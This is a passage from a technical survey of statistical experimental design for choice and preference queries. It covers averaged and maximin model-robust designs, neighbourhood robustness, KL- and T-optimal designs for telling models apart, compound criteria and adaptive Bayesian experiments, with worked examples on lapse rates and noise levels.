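Averaging D-errors also raises the problem of units again, because models with larger D-errors have more influence on the average. Under the equal-weight design, the D-error is 0.276 for the cross-sectional error-components model and 0.079 for the panel mixed logit. A 10% improvement under the first model therefore lowers the average 3.5 times as much as a 10% improvement under the second, although both models have the same weight. The difference in scale had little effect on the ranking here, since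 the equal-weight design also has the higher geometric mean of the five efficiencies, at about 90% compared with 85% for the multinomial logit design.

In simulations, the equal-weight design did worse for one model, the panel mixed logit, than its 95% efficiency suggested. Rose and colleagues drew 100 samples for each combination of design, model and sample size, and summed the squared errors of the parameter estimates. For this model, the equal-weight design had 1.7 times the error of the specialised design with 100 respondents and four times the error with 500. Even the orthogonal designs did better with 500 respondents. Unlike the determinant, a sum of squared errors depends on the units of the parameters, and with 100 samples some of the difference may be due to chance. But Ferrini and Scarpa's simulations point the same way.

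### Main effects and interactions

The models on a list may also differ in the form of the reward. *Model-robust design of conjoint choice experiments* (Yu, Goos and Vandebroek, 2008) considers designers who do not know whether features interact. It compares designs for a main-effects model, in which the values of features add up, with designs for a model that includes interactions and composite designs that account for both models. In the paper's simulations, the composite design was the most robust to a wrong model when the aim was precise prediction. The paper also concludes that a designer who is unsure about interactions should allow for them.

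The composite criterion adds the log-determinants of the two information matrices, each divided by its number of parameters:

D_robust = D_main/m_main + D_int/m_int.

Dividing D by m puts models of different sizes on the same scale. The log of a design's efficiency under either model is its D/m minus the D/m of the best design for that model. The best design's D/m is a constant, so maximising D_robust is the same as maximising the sum of the two log efficiencies. This is Läuter's approach with equal weights on two models.

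Mao and Kessels extend this to *partial profiles*, questions that keep some features identical in both options to give respondents less to compare. Which features to hold constant depends on the model. Under a main-effects model, a question gives no information about a feature that is the same in both options. But if two features interact, holding one at the same level in both options lets researchers measure the other's value at that level. In one example with six features and 24 questions, the design for the interaction model kept the first feature constant in 15 questions because it was involved in every interaction. The composite design kept that feature constant more often than the main-effects design did. Mao and Kessels found these designs with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck.

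They then tested three designs of this size against ten assumed sets of true coefficients. The main effects mostly had coefficients of 1. Either there were no interactions, or the first feature interacted with the second, the fourth or both, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The table gives the efficiency of each design relative to one made for the set being tested.

| True interactions | Main-effects design | Interaction design | Composite design |
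|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| First and second features | 90–91% | 89–90% | 96–98% |
| First and fourth features | 80–83% | 91–93% | 96–97% |
| Both pairs | 74–76% | 90–92% | 94–95% |

The composite design averaged 96%, compared with 91% for the interaction design and 84% for the main-effects design. At its worst, it would need about 6% more answers than the ideal design, while the main-effects design would need 35% more.

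Surprisingly, the composite design beats the interaction design even when both interactions are real. The prior probably explains this. The interaction design used a prior standard deviation of 1 for the interaction coefficients, but the true values were never above 0.3. Including the main-effects model in the criterion made the composite design better suited to small interactions, which the true ones happened to be. With large interactions, its advantage might disappear.

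Mao and Kessels also redesigned a survey that Luyten and colleagues published in 2015, on whether the public would prioritize preventive or curative healthcare. It had seven features and 42 questions, and each question held three features constant. The original design allowed for 12 interaction parameters, but only two of the interactions, with six parameters between them, were significant. The composite design was 90% as efficient as a design made for this final model, compared with 79% for the original design and 76% for a main-effects design.

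They simulated 500 surveys with 300 respondents each, using the final model as the truth. The total squared error was 0.0361 for the ideal design, 0.0370 for the composite design, 0.0528 for the original design and 0.0714 for the main-effects design. These results show how the designs would perform if the final model were right. Part of the composite design's advantage over the original comes from a better search method. When Mao and Kessels ran the older search method and their own with the same criterion and running time in 144 other settings, the older method's designs had an average relative efficiency of 93%.

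### Weights and missing models

The weights in the average are subjective, and their meaning varies. For Rose and colleagues, a weight is the chance that the analyst will fit a given model, while in the one-weight example it is the chance that people answer in a certain way. These chances can differ, because an analyst may well fit a simple model while believing that people follow a more complicated one.

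The choice of weights hardly mattered in the survey of Rose and colleagues, where the efficiency under any one model varied by at most 3 percentage points across three sets of weights. The one-weight example is much more sensitive because the best questions for its two models are so different. If the designer considers β = 1 twice as likely as β = 3, average efficiency is highest at a strength of 2.1, where the efficiency is 98% under β = 1 but only 17% under β = 3. This modest change in the weights almost removes the protection against β = 3. When the designer averages the logarithms of the efficiencies instead, the best strength moves only to 1.44, with efficiencies of 73% and 55%. A designer who has little confidence in the weights therefore has a further reason to average logarithms.

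No choice of weights protects against a model that is missing from the list. The strength of 1.19, which was best on the log scale at even odds, has an efficiency of 9% if the true β is 6. If β is 3 but people also lapse 10% of the time, its efficiency drops from 77% to 39%. The simulations by Mao and Kessels don't test this case, because all their true models lie between the main-effects model and the full interaction model, and the composite criterion includes both.

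Adding models to the list can remedy this, but it weakens the protection for the models already there. If β can be 1, 3 or 6 with equal weights, the best design on the log scale uses two strengths, with about four fifths of the questions at 0.6 and the rest at 2.1. Efficiency rises from 9% to 59% for β = 6 but falls from 58% to 36% for β = 1.

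## Designing for the worst model in the set

An average can hide a poor result under one model behind good results under the others, and it requires the designer to put a weight on every model. A *maximin design* needs no weights. It is the design whose lowest efficiency over the listed models is as high as possible, so the designer looks for the design ξ that maximises

min_m Eff_m(ξ),

where Eff_m(ξ) is the efficiency of ξ under model m. If this minimum is 66%, the designer needs at most 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times as many questions as someone who knew the right model, whichever listed model is right.

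Maximin lies at one end of a scale that also contains the averages. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, describes a family of criteria that Dette and Studden used for polynomials of uncertain degree:

(Σ_m π_m Eff_m(ξ)^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the average efficiency, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the average on the log scale. Setting p = −1 is equivalent to averaging the number of questions, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest efficiency counts. In the one-weight example with β equal to 1 or 3, the best question strength rises as p falls, from 1.0 for the average efficiency to 1.32 for the maximin design.

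### Why the criterion compares efficiencies

Some models yield little information whatever the questions. These models would determine the design if the designer instead maximised the lowest raw information or, equivalently, minimised the largest variance.

Suppose that β is 1 and the weight w is either 1 or 3. For any fixed question, the variance of the estimated weight is larger at w = 3, so minimising the worst-case variance gives x = 0.8, the locally optimal question for w = 3. The possibility that w is 1 does not affect this choice, and the question's efficiency is only 31% if w is 1. Comparing efficiencies instead of variances removes this imbalance and gives a maximin question of x = 1.32.

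Raw variance is still the right measure for an experimenter who needs a fixed standard error whatever the truth. When w is 3, a standard error of 0.3 requires about 230 answers at x = 0.8 and about 350 at x = 1.32. Efficiency instead measures how much the designer loses by not knowing the model.

### Finding the design

The search starts by finding the best design for each model separately, because a design's efficiency under a model is measured relative to the best design for that model. The computer then takes a candidate design, calculates its efficiency under each model, and changes a question or adjusts the questions' shares to raise the lowest efficiency. As that efficiency rises, another usually falls, until two or more models tie for the lowest efficiency. The search ends when no change raises all the tied efficiencies at once.

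With one parameter and a fixed list of possible questions, finding the mixture whose lowest efficiency across the models is highest is a linear programme. A mixture's efficiency is the average of its questions' efficiencies, weighted by their shares s_i, so the programme maximises t over the shares, subject to Σ_i s_i Eff_m(x_i) ≥ t for every model m. With several parameters, the efficiencies are no longer linear in the shares, but they are still concave, so any local optimum over the shares is also a global one. This is not guaranteed when the search also has to choose the questions.

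### One compromise question or a mixture

For β equal to 1 or 3, the designer could ask only one compromise question or mix the two locally optimal ones.

| Design | Efficiency if β = 1 | Efficiency if β = 3 | Most questions needed, relative to the right model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at x = 2.4 | 100% | 9% | 11.4 times |
| All at x = 0.8 | 31% | 100% | 3.2 times |
| 43% at x = 2.4, 57% at x = 0.8 | 61% | 61% | 1.6 times |
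| All at x = 1.32 | 66% | 66% | 1.5 times |

The compromise question does better than a mixture because efficiency is nearly flat around its peak. A question slightly stronger than x = 0.8 loses almost no efficiency if β is 3 and already gains some if β is 1. In a mixture, each question moved from 0.8 to 2.4 loses 91 points of efficiency if β is 3 and gains only 69 if β is 1.

If the two noise levels differ by a factor of more than about 3.1, however, some mixture of questions does better than any single question, because a question halfway between two distant peaks gives little information under both models. With β equal to 1 or 6, the best single question has a strength of 0.86 and guarantees 35% efficiency. A nearly even mixture of the two locally optimal questions, x = 2.4 and x = 0.4, guarantees 52%.

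When uncertainty is wide, a design therefore tends to need more kinds of question. Wiens reports that King and Wong found minimax designs for the two-parameter logistic model with as many as nine distinct settings, depending on the parameter ranges, although two settings are enough to estimate the parameters.

### Nested models

A mixture is also necessary when one model contains another and the larger model has more parameters than a single question can determine. Suppose a room can be cold, medium or warm, coded −1, 0 and 1. The reward may be linear in temperature, or it may be quadratic, with a second weight on the square of the temperature. Assume the respondent is nearly indifferent between the options, so that the information does not depend on the weights.

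Under the straight-line model, the best design always compares warm with cold. Its efficiency under the curved model is zero because the two options have the same squared value, so comparing them gives no information about curvature. The best design for the curved model divides the questions equally among all three pairs and is 50% efficient under the straight-line model. The maximin design uses 11 of every 15 questions to compare warm with cold and two for each of the other pairs, and it is 80% efficient under both models. Maximizing the average log efficiency instead would give 75% under the straight-line model and 87% under the curved model.

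In *Maximin Model Robust Discrete Choice Experiments*, Errore, Nachstheim and Li (2013) applied the maximin criterion to three nested models of this kind. The smallest model adds up the values of features, the next also includes interactions between features, and the largest is a full second-order model. They first maximised the lowest of the three efficiencies for ordinary linear models, then extended the method to choice experiments. Their conference abstract gives no efficiencies, and Errore's *Advanced Statistical Tools for Six Sigma and other Industrial Applications* describes most of her work on designs for choice experiments as still in progress.

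The maximin rule would select the composite design from the three that Mao and Kessels tested. Its efficiency never fell below 94%, even though they built it by averaging. A search that directly maximized the lowest efficiency might improve on this, but only slightly.

### Guarding against small unknown departures

All these calculations assume that the analyst will eventually fit the right model. Another tradition assumes that the analyst will go on fitting the simple model although it is slightly wrong, and that nobody can list the ways in which it might be wrong. Huber started this work in 1975 with straight-line regression, and Wiens later extended it to more general models. The true response is taken to be

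f(x)ᵀθ + ψ(x),

where f(x)ᵀθ is the model to be fitted and ψ is an unknown departure from it. To separate the two, the parameters θ are defined as those that fit the true response best over the whole range of settings, so ψ is whatever the best fit leaves over. The designer limits only its total size, requiring that the integral of ψ² be at most τ²/n for n observations. The bound shrinks with n so that bias and standard error stay comparable. With a fixed bound, bias would dominate any large experiment.

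The worst mean squared error over all such departures is then proportional to

(1 − ν)V(ξ) + νB(ξ).

Here V is the variance of the predictions, B comes from the bias under the worst departure, and ν = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. At ν = 0 the designer trusts the model and gets the classical optimal design. At ν = 1 only bias matters, and the best design spreads the observations evenly, much as Box and Draper had found. For values in between, Wiens describes spreading the classical design's repeated settings into nearby clusters as a "naive yet sensible and near optimal method". In one of his examples, with 20 observations and an approximately cubic curve, the design keeps both ends of the range but uses five neighbouring settings on each side of the centre.

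The same method works for preference queries. Let β and w be 1, and let the possible strengths be 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2. Suppose the log-odds at these strengths can depart from the Bradley–Terry model in any pattern whose squares sum to at most 0.25. If all questions have strength 2.4, the worst departure shifts the estimated weight by 0.19. If the questions are spread evenly over the five strengths, the worst shift is about 0.04, because a departure that pushes the estimate one way at some strengths must push it the other way elsewhere. Spreading the questions lowers efficiency by 8%, but after 100 answers it reduces the worst root-mean-square error from 0.24 to 0.16.

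This protection depends on treating the best-fitting weight as the true one. Lapses pull the estimate down at every strength, so spreading the questions does not cancel their effect. If people lapse 10% of the time and the analyst ignores it, the spread design gives a weight 20% too low, while x = 2.4 alone gives one 19% too low. A neighbourhood design makes the estimate less sensitive to which questions the designer chose, but it cannot correct an error that all the questions share.

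Huber's set of departures also has a mathematical drawback, because it contains departures that are zero almost everywhere, with tall spikes at exactly the settings used. Any design with finitely many settings therefore has an unlimited worst-case error. Wiens prefers to approximate a continuous design rather than make the set of departures unrealistically small. The problem does not arise with a finite menu of questions, as in the example above.

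The worst case is much harder to calculate for yes-or-no answers. Adewale (2006), in *Robust Integer-Valued Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, explains that the error depends on the unknown departure from the assumed model in too complicated a way for the minimax method to carry over easily from linear models. He therefore averages the mean squared error of the predictions over the neighbourhood, and calls the resulting designs "minave". He does the same for an incorrect link function, such as a logit in place of a probit, and for answers that vary more than the model allows. Adewale and Wiens (2009), in *Robust designs for misspecified logistic models*, develop criteria of this kind for logistic regression. This tradition has therefore largely moved from the worst case back to averages for the models closest to preference queries, though it averages over a much richer set of alternatives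 than a short list of named models.

### Robust optimisation of conjoint designs

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to infer from ratings or choices how much people value each feature of a product. In *Three essays on conjoint analysis*, Leszkiewicz (2014) designs conjoint surveys using a worst-case method from robust optimisation. The response model is fixed, usually as a logit, but the designer knows only a range for each weight. The best design minimises the largest variance over those ranges.

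A range contains infinitely many possible weights, so the computer cannot check them all. Leszkiewicz uses an algorithm that finds the best design against a short list of weights, then searches the whole range for the weights at which this design does worst and adds them to the list. It repeats these steps until the new worst case is no worse than the worst case already on the list, up to a small tolerance.

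In a simple example with one feature and four questions of four options each, she compared a worst-case design for weights between −1 and 1 with a design that assumed a weight of zero. The zero-weight design had the lower variance only when the true weight was between about −0.5 and 0.6. Designs that averaged over a normal prior were better than the worst-case design over a wider range. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the averaged design was better within about 1.4 of zero, where that prior puts 84% of its probability. With a standard deviation of 3, it was better within about 2.4, which covers 58%. If the prior is right, the averaged design is therefore more likely to be better, but the worst-case design is better when the true weight is in the tails.

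Leszkiewicz then compared larger worst-case designs with eight published ones, using every combination of true weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. The worst-case design had the smaller variance, measured by the determinant, in 72% to 99% of combinations against three designs that assumed zero weights, 67% to 70% against two that assumed particular non-zero weights, and 65% to 93% against three averaged designs. The published designs also had very large variance much more often.

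These percentages probably make the worst-case designs look better than they are. They count every combination equally, including ones that reverse the preferences the published designs assumed. A designer who knows that people prefer lower prices would not want to compromise the design to guard against the opposite. Some of the advantage over the zero-weight designs may also come from variety, since those designs repeat a few questions while the questions in hers are all different. Because her criterion uses raw variance, it can give the largest weights in the range too much influence, as in the one-weight example.

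### When an implausible model dictates the questions

The main objection to maximin designs is that they ignore how plausible each model is. Leszkiewicz concedes that her approach is conservative, and comparing efficiencies instead of variances does not fix this. Suppose a designer is nearly sure that β is 1 or 3 but adds β = 6 to the list to be safe. The table compares the original maximin question with two designs that account for the new model.

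| Design | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at x = 1.32 | 66% | 66% | 5% |
| 57% at x = 0.52, 43% at x = 2.2 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 37% at x = 0.65, 63% at x = 1.63 | 60% | 60% | 26% |

The mixture in the middle row is the maximin design for all three models. It needs about 30% more questions than x = 1.32 in the cases the designer expects. The design would be the same even if the designer thought β = 6 had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

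A maximin design implies weights on the models, although the designer never states any. If the questions can be asked in any proportions, the design also maximises a weighted average of the efficiencies, and the optimisation determines the weights. For β = 1 and β = 3, the weights are about 59% and 41% respectively. If β = 6 is added, it receives about a third of the total weight, which few designers would choose for a model they barely believe in.

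One response is to remove implausible models from the list. At β = 6, if one option is better by 1, people choose it 99.8% of the time. If earlier respondents made errors in a few per cent of such comparisons, the designer can drop that noise level. Leszkiewicz makes a similar point about ranges of weights. A narrow range gives designs that do about as well as the published ones near the weights those designs assume, while a wide range gives more protection but larger variances near those weights. Pruning brings back judgements of plausibility, but the designer only has to decide whether each model belongs on the list, which is easier to defend than a precise probability. Including or excluding a borderline model can still change the design abruptly.

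A designer who is reluctant to drop a model can instead set a minimum efficiency under it. The last row of the table shows a design that keeps about a quarter of the possible efficiency under β = 6 and maximises the lower of the other two efficiencies. It needs about 10% more questions than x = 1.32 if β is 1 or 3. If β is 6, it needs about four times as many as the best design for that noise level, while x = 1.32 needs about 19 times as many. Errore (2021), in *Experimental Design based on Compound Optimization Criteria*, cites a result of Cook and Wong that optimising one criterion under a floor on another is equivalent to optimising some weighted combination of the two. A designer may find the floor easier to choose than the weight, because it depends on how many extra questions would be tolerable in an unlikely case rather than on how unlikely the case is.

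## Questions that tell choice models apart

Averaging and maximin designs both protect a designer who does not know how people answer, but they may not help the designer find out, especially if they repeat a single question. A *discriminating design* is chosen to show which of several response models is true. The designer can then tailor later questions to that model, and the analyst can avoid bias by fitting it.

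To tell choice models apart, a designer can look for questions to which they predict different answers, but those predictions depend on each model's free parameters. Two models may disagree sharply at the parameter values the designer assumes, then agree once an analyst has fitted both to the data.

### Refitting the rival before comparing it

Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this problem in 1975 with a criterion called *T-optimality*. It applies to measurements with normally distributed errors of constant size. The designer takes one model as true, with known parameters and mean response η₁(x). The rival predicts η₂(x, θ₂), where the parameters θ₂ are free. For a design ξ that puts a share s_i of the measurements at setting x_i, the criterion is

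T(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ_i s_i (η₁(x_i) − η₂(x_i, θ₂))².

To find the minimum, the computer refits the rival model for each candidate design so that its predictions are as close to the truth as possible, then measures the remaining distance. The designer picks the design for which this distance is largest.

Suppose the true relation is x² on the range from −1 to 1, and the rival model is a straight line. The T-optimal design puts half of the measurements at the centre and a quarter at each end. The best-fitting line is then flat at ½ and differs from the true curve by ½ at all three settings. A design chosen by comparing the curve with a flat line at zero would put all the measurements at the two ends, where the gap is largest. It could not detect any curvature, because a flat line at 1 passes through both ends exactly.

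Answers to preference queries are discrete, so squared distances between means are not the natural measure. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir extended the criterion in 2007 by using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to an answer, when the true model generates the answers. In the form given by Aletti, May and Tommasi (2014), in *KL-optimum designs*, adapted to a finite set of questions, the criterion is

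KL(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σ_i s_i Σ_y p₁(y | x_i) log [p₁(y | x_i) / p₂(y | x_i, θ₂)].

This quantity is proportional to the T-criterion when errors are normal with constant variance. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Multiplying it by the number of questions gives the expected log-likelihood ratio between the true model and the best-fitting version of its rival. When the log-likelihood ratio reaches 3, the data are about 20 times as probable under the true model as under the rival.

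The criterion depends on which model is assumed to be true. The lapse model contains the plain logit model as the special case λ = 0, so if the logit model is true, the lapse model can match its choice probabilities exactly, and the divergence is zero under every design. For nested models, the designer therefore has to treat the larger model as true and guess its parameter values.

### Lapses against plain logit

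Suppose that β and w are both 1 and that people lapse 10% of the time. On a question of strength 10, they pick the better option in 95% of cases, while a plain logit model with w = 1 predicts 99.995%. If the logit model's weight stayed at 1, each answer would add 0.30 nats on average to the log-likelihood ratio, so ten questions would be enough to bring its expected value to 3.

But an analyst who fits the plain logit model will not keep the weight at 1. A weight of 0.29 predicts 95% at x = 10, so the divergence falls from 0.30 to zero. The same happens at any other single strength, because one free weight can always reproduce one percentage. The designer needs at least two strengths, so that a weight that fits the answers at one won't fit those at the other.

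| Design | Best-fitting weight under plain logit | Nats per question | Questions for an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at x = 10 | 0.29 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Half at x = 1, half at x = 5 | 0.61 | 0.005 | about 640 |
| Half at x = 1, half at x = 10 | 0.33 | 0.018 | about 160 |
| 59% at x = 2.4, 41% at x = 10 | 0.47 | 0.045 | about 67 |

In the third design, the weight has to drop to 0.33 to account for the errors at x = 10. A plain logit model with that weight predicts that people choose the better option only 58% of the time at x = 1, but they choose it 71% of the time.

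The last row is the KL-optimal design if no question can be stronger than 10. Aletti and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds such designs, and its steps show why the third row is not the best. The algorithm refits the rival to the current design, finds the question strength at which the refitted rival is furthest from the truth, and shifts some of the questions to that strength. If it starts with half the questions at x = 1 and half at x = 10, the refitted weight is 0.33, and the largest divergence, 0.10 nats, is at a strength of about 2.8. The algorithm adds questions there and repeats these steps until no question has a divergence noticeably above the design's average.

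The design's efficiency is at least the ratio of that average to the largest divergence, so the designer can stop once this ratio reaches, say, 99%. At the start the ratio is only 18%, although the true efficiency is about 41%. Aletti and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when both models are generalized linear models of the usual kinds, such as logit and probit, if the starting design can estimate all the parameters and each step shifts the best possible share of the questions.

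These counts depend heavily on how strong a question can be. If the limit is 5 instead of 10, the best design yields only 0.007 nats per question and needs about 400 questions. The counts also depend on the lapse rate. If people lapse 2% of the time instead of 10%, the design in the last row needs about 220 questions instead of 67.

An expected ratio of 3 also doesn't guarantee that any particular set of answers will reach it. About 28 of the 67 questions have a strength of 10, and people who lapse 10% of the time answer all 28 correctly in about a quarter of cases, leaving the analyst no direct sign of lapses. The calculation assumes that people lapse as often on obvious questions as on difficult ones. If obvious differences make people more attentive, a lapse rate estimated from the strong questions will be too low for the others.

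### Which differences are worth finding

Some pairs of models can be told apart with only one kind of question. For example, a single three-option question is enough to separate regret from utility, which is impossible with paired comparisons. Take the options (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) again, with a weight of 1 on each feature. Under P-RRM, people choose the middle option 58% of the time. Under a linear logit model, the middle option's reward is the average of the other two whatever the weights, so its share cannot exceed one third. Each answer yields 0.12 nats on average, so about 25 answers are enough for an expected log ratio of 3.

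This result depends on which parts of the rival model can be refitted. If the reward can have diminishing returns, so that the first unit of a feature is worth more than the second, a logit model can give the middle option any share of one third or more. The same 25 answers would then rule out a linear reward but not reward maximisation in general. A designer who wants to test the decision rule itself has to include models with these more flexible rewards among the rivals.

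Other differences take a great many questions to detect. If people follow the probit model matched to β = 1, the best design for ruling out a logit model yields about 0.0015 nats per question and needs roughly 2,000 questions. But which of the two models is true hardly affects the choice of questions, since x = 2.4, the question chosen for the logit model, is still 98% efficient under the probit model. A designer who only wants to learn the reward therefore has little reason to tell them apart. Lapses are more worth testing for, because ignoring them biases the estimated weight and a moderate number of questions can reveal them.

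### Combining discrimination with estimation

Questions that reveal lapses may provide little information about the reward. If the plain logit model is right, a question of strength 10 is only about 1% efficient for estimating w. If people lapse at a known rate of 10%, its efficiency is close to zero. A designer who uses many questions to test for lapses will therefore learn less about w, and will regret it if people turn out not to lapse.

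A *compound criterion* combines the two aims. The usual form is a weighted sum of log efficiencies,

κ log Eff_disc(ξ) + (1 − κ) log Eff_est(ξ),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Eff_disc is the design's divergence relative to that of the KL-optimal design, and Eff_est is its efficiency for estimating the parameters. Atkinson's *DT-optimality* is the version that combines the T-criterion with D-optimality. As in averages over models, the logarithms rule out any design that fails completely at one of its aims.

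In the lapse example, moderate questions serve both aims. A strength of 2.4 is best for estimating w under the plain logit model, and the KL-optimal design also uses it. If the designer considers only strengths 2.4 and 10, all that remains is to choose what share of the questions to ask at each strength.

| Share at x = 10 | Efficiency for discrimination | Efficiency for w under plain logit | Questions for an expected log-likelihood ratio of 3 |
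|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | no number is enough |
| 10% | 41% | 90% | about 160 |
| 12.5% | 50% | 88% | about 130 |
| 30% | 93% | 70% | about 72 |
| 41% | 100% | 59% | about 67 |

With κ = ½, the compound design puts about 30% of the questions at x = 10. It loses 7% of the discrimination efficiency and needs about 1.4 times as many questions to estimate the weight w as a design that ignores lapses. The first few questions at x = 10 are the most useful. A design with a tenth of its questions at x = 10 and the rest at x = 2.4 detects lapses about as fast as the equal split between x = 1 and x = 10, and its efficiency for estimating w is 90%, compared with 23% for the equal split.

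The designer can instead set a minimum for one efficiency, as for an implausible model in a maximin design. Requiring at least 50% efficiency for discrimination gives the design with 12.5% of the questions at x = 10, which is 88% efficient for the weight. Requiring at least 90% efficiency for the weight gives the design with about 10% of the questions at x = 10.

In *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination*, Pukelsheim and Rosenberger (1993) compare both approaches on a textbook problem. An experimenter hopes that a quadratic curve describes the data but wants to guard against a cubic one. The design should therefore let the experimenter test for a cubic term and estimate whichever curve the test supports. Measurements can be taken anywhere between −1 and 1.

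| Design | Cubic term | All parameters, cubic model | All parameters, quadratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the cubic term | 100% | 93% | 75% |
| Best for the cubic model | 85% | 100% | 87% |
| Best for the quadratic model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Compound design for the two models | 66% | 98% | 91% |
| Best for the quadratic model with at least 50% for the cubic term | 50% | 93% | 94% |
| Equal shares at five evenly spaced settings | 72% | 94% | 84% |

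Only the design that assumes the quadratic model fails badly. It uses three settings, and any three points lie on a quadratic curve, so it cannot detect a cubic term. Raising the efficiency for that term from zero to 50% lowers efficiency under the quadratic model by just 6%. Even the last design, which involves no optimisation, is at least 72% efficient for every aim. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger explain that its five settings happen to include the ones several optimal designs use. An even spread would do worse in the lapse example, where many intermediate strengths contribute little to either aim.

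Designs chosen only for discrimination can have the opposite problem. *Optimal discrimination designs* (Dette and Titoff, 2009) shows that for nested linear models, a T-optimal design usually has too few distinct settings to estimate all the parameters of the larger model, so an experimenter could establish that the larger model is right and still be unable to fit it. Including an estimation term for the larger model in a compound criterion prevents this.

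The conflict between the aims is smaller if the analyst has to estimate the lapse rate anyway. The table of designs for the lapse example gives precision under the plain logit model. If people instead lapse 10% of the time and the analyst fits both the lapse rate and the weight, strong questions also help estimate the weight, because they separate its effect from that of the lapse rate.

With a maximum strength of 10, the best design for estimating the weight alone puts 27% of its questions at x = 10 and the rest near x = 1.6. By this standard, the compound design and the KL-optimal design, which is chosen without considering estimation, are both 75% efficient. A design that uses only x = 2.4 has an efficiency of zero. So if lapses are likely, a designer can justify making a substantial share of the questions very easy, even if telling the models apart is not itself a goal.

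### The Bayesian version

KL-optimality needs a guess of the true model's parameters, and it treats the models unequally by taking one as true. *Adaptive design optimization* avoids both problems by averaging over the models and their parameters. *Adaptive Design Optimization*, by Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, presents the method as a way to discriminate between models in cognitive science. The method chooses the question with the largest expected information about which model is true, which is the term I(m; y) in the joint criterion for models and parameters. After each stage, the computer updates the probabilities of the models and their parameters, then chooses again.

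No refitting takes place in this calculation. Each model's prediction is an average over its parameter values,

p(y | m, x) = ∫ p(y | θ, m, x) p(θ | m) dθ,

with the values weighted by their current probability. As answers arrive, this probability concentrates on the values that fit them, so the rival gradually gets its best chance. At the start, however, the prior decides which excuses the rival has.

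Earlier, with the weight equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, a single answer at x = 10 yielded 0.019 bits about lapses, more than an answer at a moderate strength. The KL-criterion, however, gives a value of zero to a design made up entirely of such questions. These questions can be informative in the Bayesian calculation because the prior excludes a weight of 0.29. With either of the two allowed weights, an attentive person errs at most 0.7% of the time at x = 10, so an error there points to a lapse. If small weights are possible, the system may attribute errors to lapses when people simply do not care much about the feature. A designer who distrusts the prior can include questions at two or more well-separated strengths.

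Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, applied the method to the long-standing question of which formula describes how recall declines with time. The three candidates, a power curve, an exponential and a hyperbola, are hard to tell apart because each can be adjusted to follow the others closely. Participants studied lists of six words and tried to recall them after a delay of 1 to 40 seconds. The researchers ran four separate experiments of five stages each, and at each stage the computer chose three delays for a new participant.

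In the first stage the computer chose delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, over which the power curve predicted a much steeper decline than the other two curves. Once the data had narrowed down the parameters, the computer moved the longest delay to about 35 seconds. Two of the experiments strongly supported the power curve, with probabilities of 89% and over 99%. The other two experiments were inconclusive, with the exponential leading at 53% in one and the hyperbola at 51% in the other.

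Cavagnaro and colleagues describe the early stages of two experiments in which the second-stage participants had very different patterns of recall, leading to opposite conclusions. The computer updated a single set of parameters across participants, so differences between people could look like evidence about the models. The same could happen with preference queries if the analyst pools answers from people with different noise levels.

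### Experiments on how people choose

Researchers have also applied adaptive designs to choices between gambles, which resemble preference queries. In *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013) simulated people who followed expected utility, weighted expected utility or one of two versions of prospect theory, and selected each pair of gambles based on the previous choices. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) compares six theories of risky choice in an experiment. It groups each theory with the noisy patterns of answers that the theory could produce, so an inconsistent answer does not by itself count against a theory. This is useful for reward learning, which also requires separating a different decision rule from ordinary errors.

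*Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2018) compared an optimised experiment with the one experts would have run. Both used the Stop-Go game. The first player knows which of two states the world is in and chooses to stop or go. If the first player goes, the second player, who does not know the state, chooses left or right. The payoffs depend on the state and on both choices. An experimenter can vary the probability of the first state and the highest payoff, A, which ranged from 2 to 6.

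There were three candidate models of how people play. In one, players follow the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to the other and draws the correct inference from the other's move. In another, the second player learns nothing from the first player's decision to go. In the third, players form beliefs from what their opponents did in earlier rounds. The computer searched for the settings that maximized the expected log-likelihood ratio between one model and a mixture of the others. It averaged over each model's parameters instead of refitting them.

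The best settings were even odds for the two states and a value of A as close to 2 as possible, which is also the cheapest experiment in the range. Balietti and colleagues then invited 811 researchers, mostly in economics, to suggest settings, and 55 completed the survey. Their suggestions varied widely, and they had little confidence in them. The most common suggestion also had even odds but set A to 6, the most expensive value, where the predicted information was lower according to the calculation.

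They ran five versions of the game online, including the optimised one, the one experts chose and the original from a 1996 experiment. The likelihoods of the three models differed most in the optimised and original versions, as the calculation had predicted. The equilibrium model fitted best overall, but the model of learning from opponents' past moves fitted best with the experts' settings. An experimenter who had run only that version would have drawn a different conclusion.

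Balietti and colleagues conclude that optimised experiments reduce the resources needed to choose between models, but they do not say how many participants the method saved. Their original search took about 72 hours on a computing cluster, even for a simplified game with two players. They cut this to about an hour on a laptop by simulating a sample of likely results instead of enumerating all of them, and by searching the settings selectively. Optimisation does not always save much data. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* points out that it gains little when the data are noisy under every design, or when a design made by hand already separates the models almost perfectly.

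Balietti and colleagues then added a fourth model, in which players repeat actions that have paid off before. It explained the answers better than the other three in all five versions of the game. The optimised experiment had separated the original models well, but the best of them was still not a good description of how people play. Similarly, if the candidate models for preference queries are all logit models with different noise levels, a discriminating design will identify the best noise level even when the real problem is lapses. Comparing the observed shares of answers with the winning model's predictions at several question strengths can reveal this mismatch, provided the design includes more strengths than the model has free parameters.

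## Choosing questions one at a time when the likelihood may be wrong

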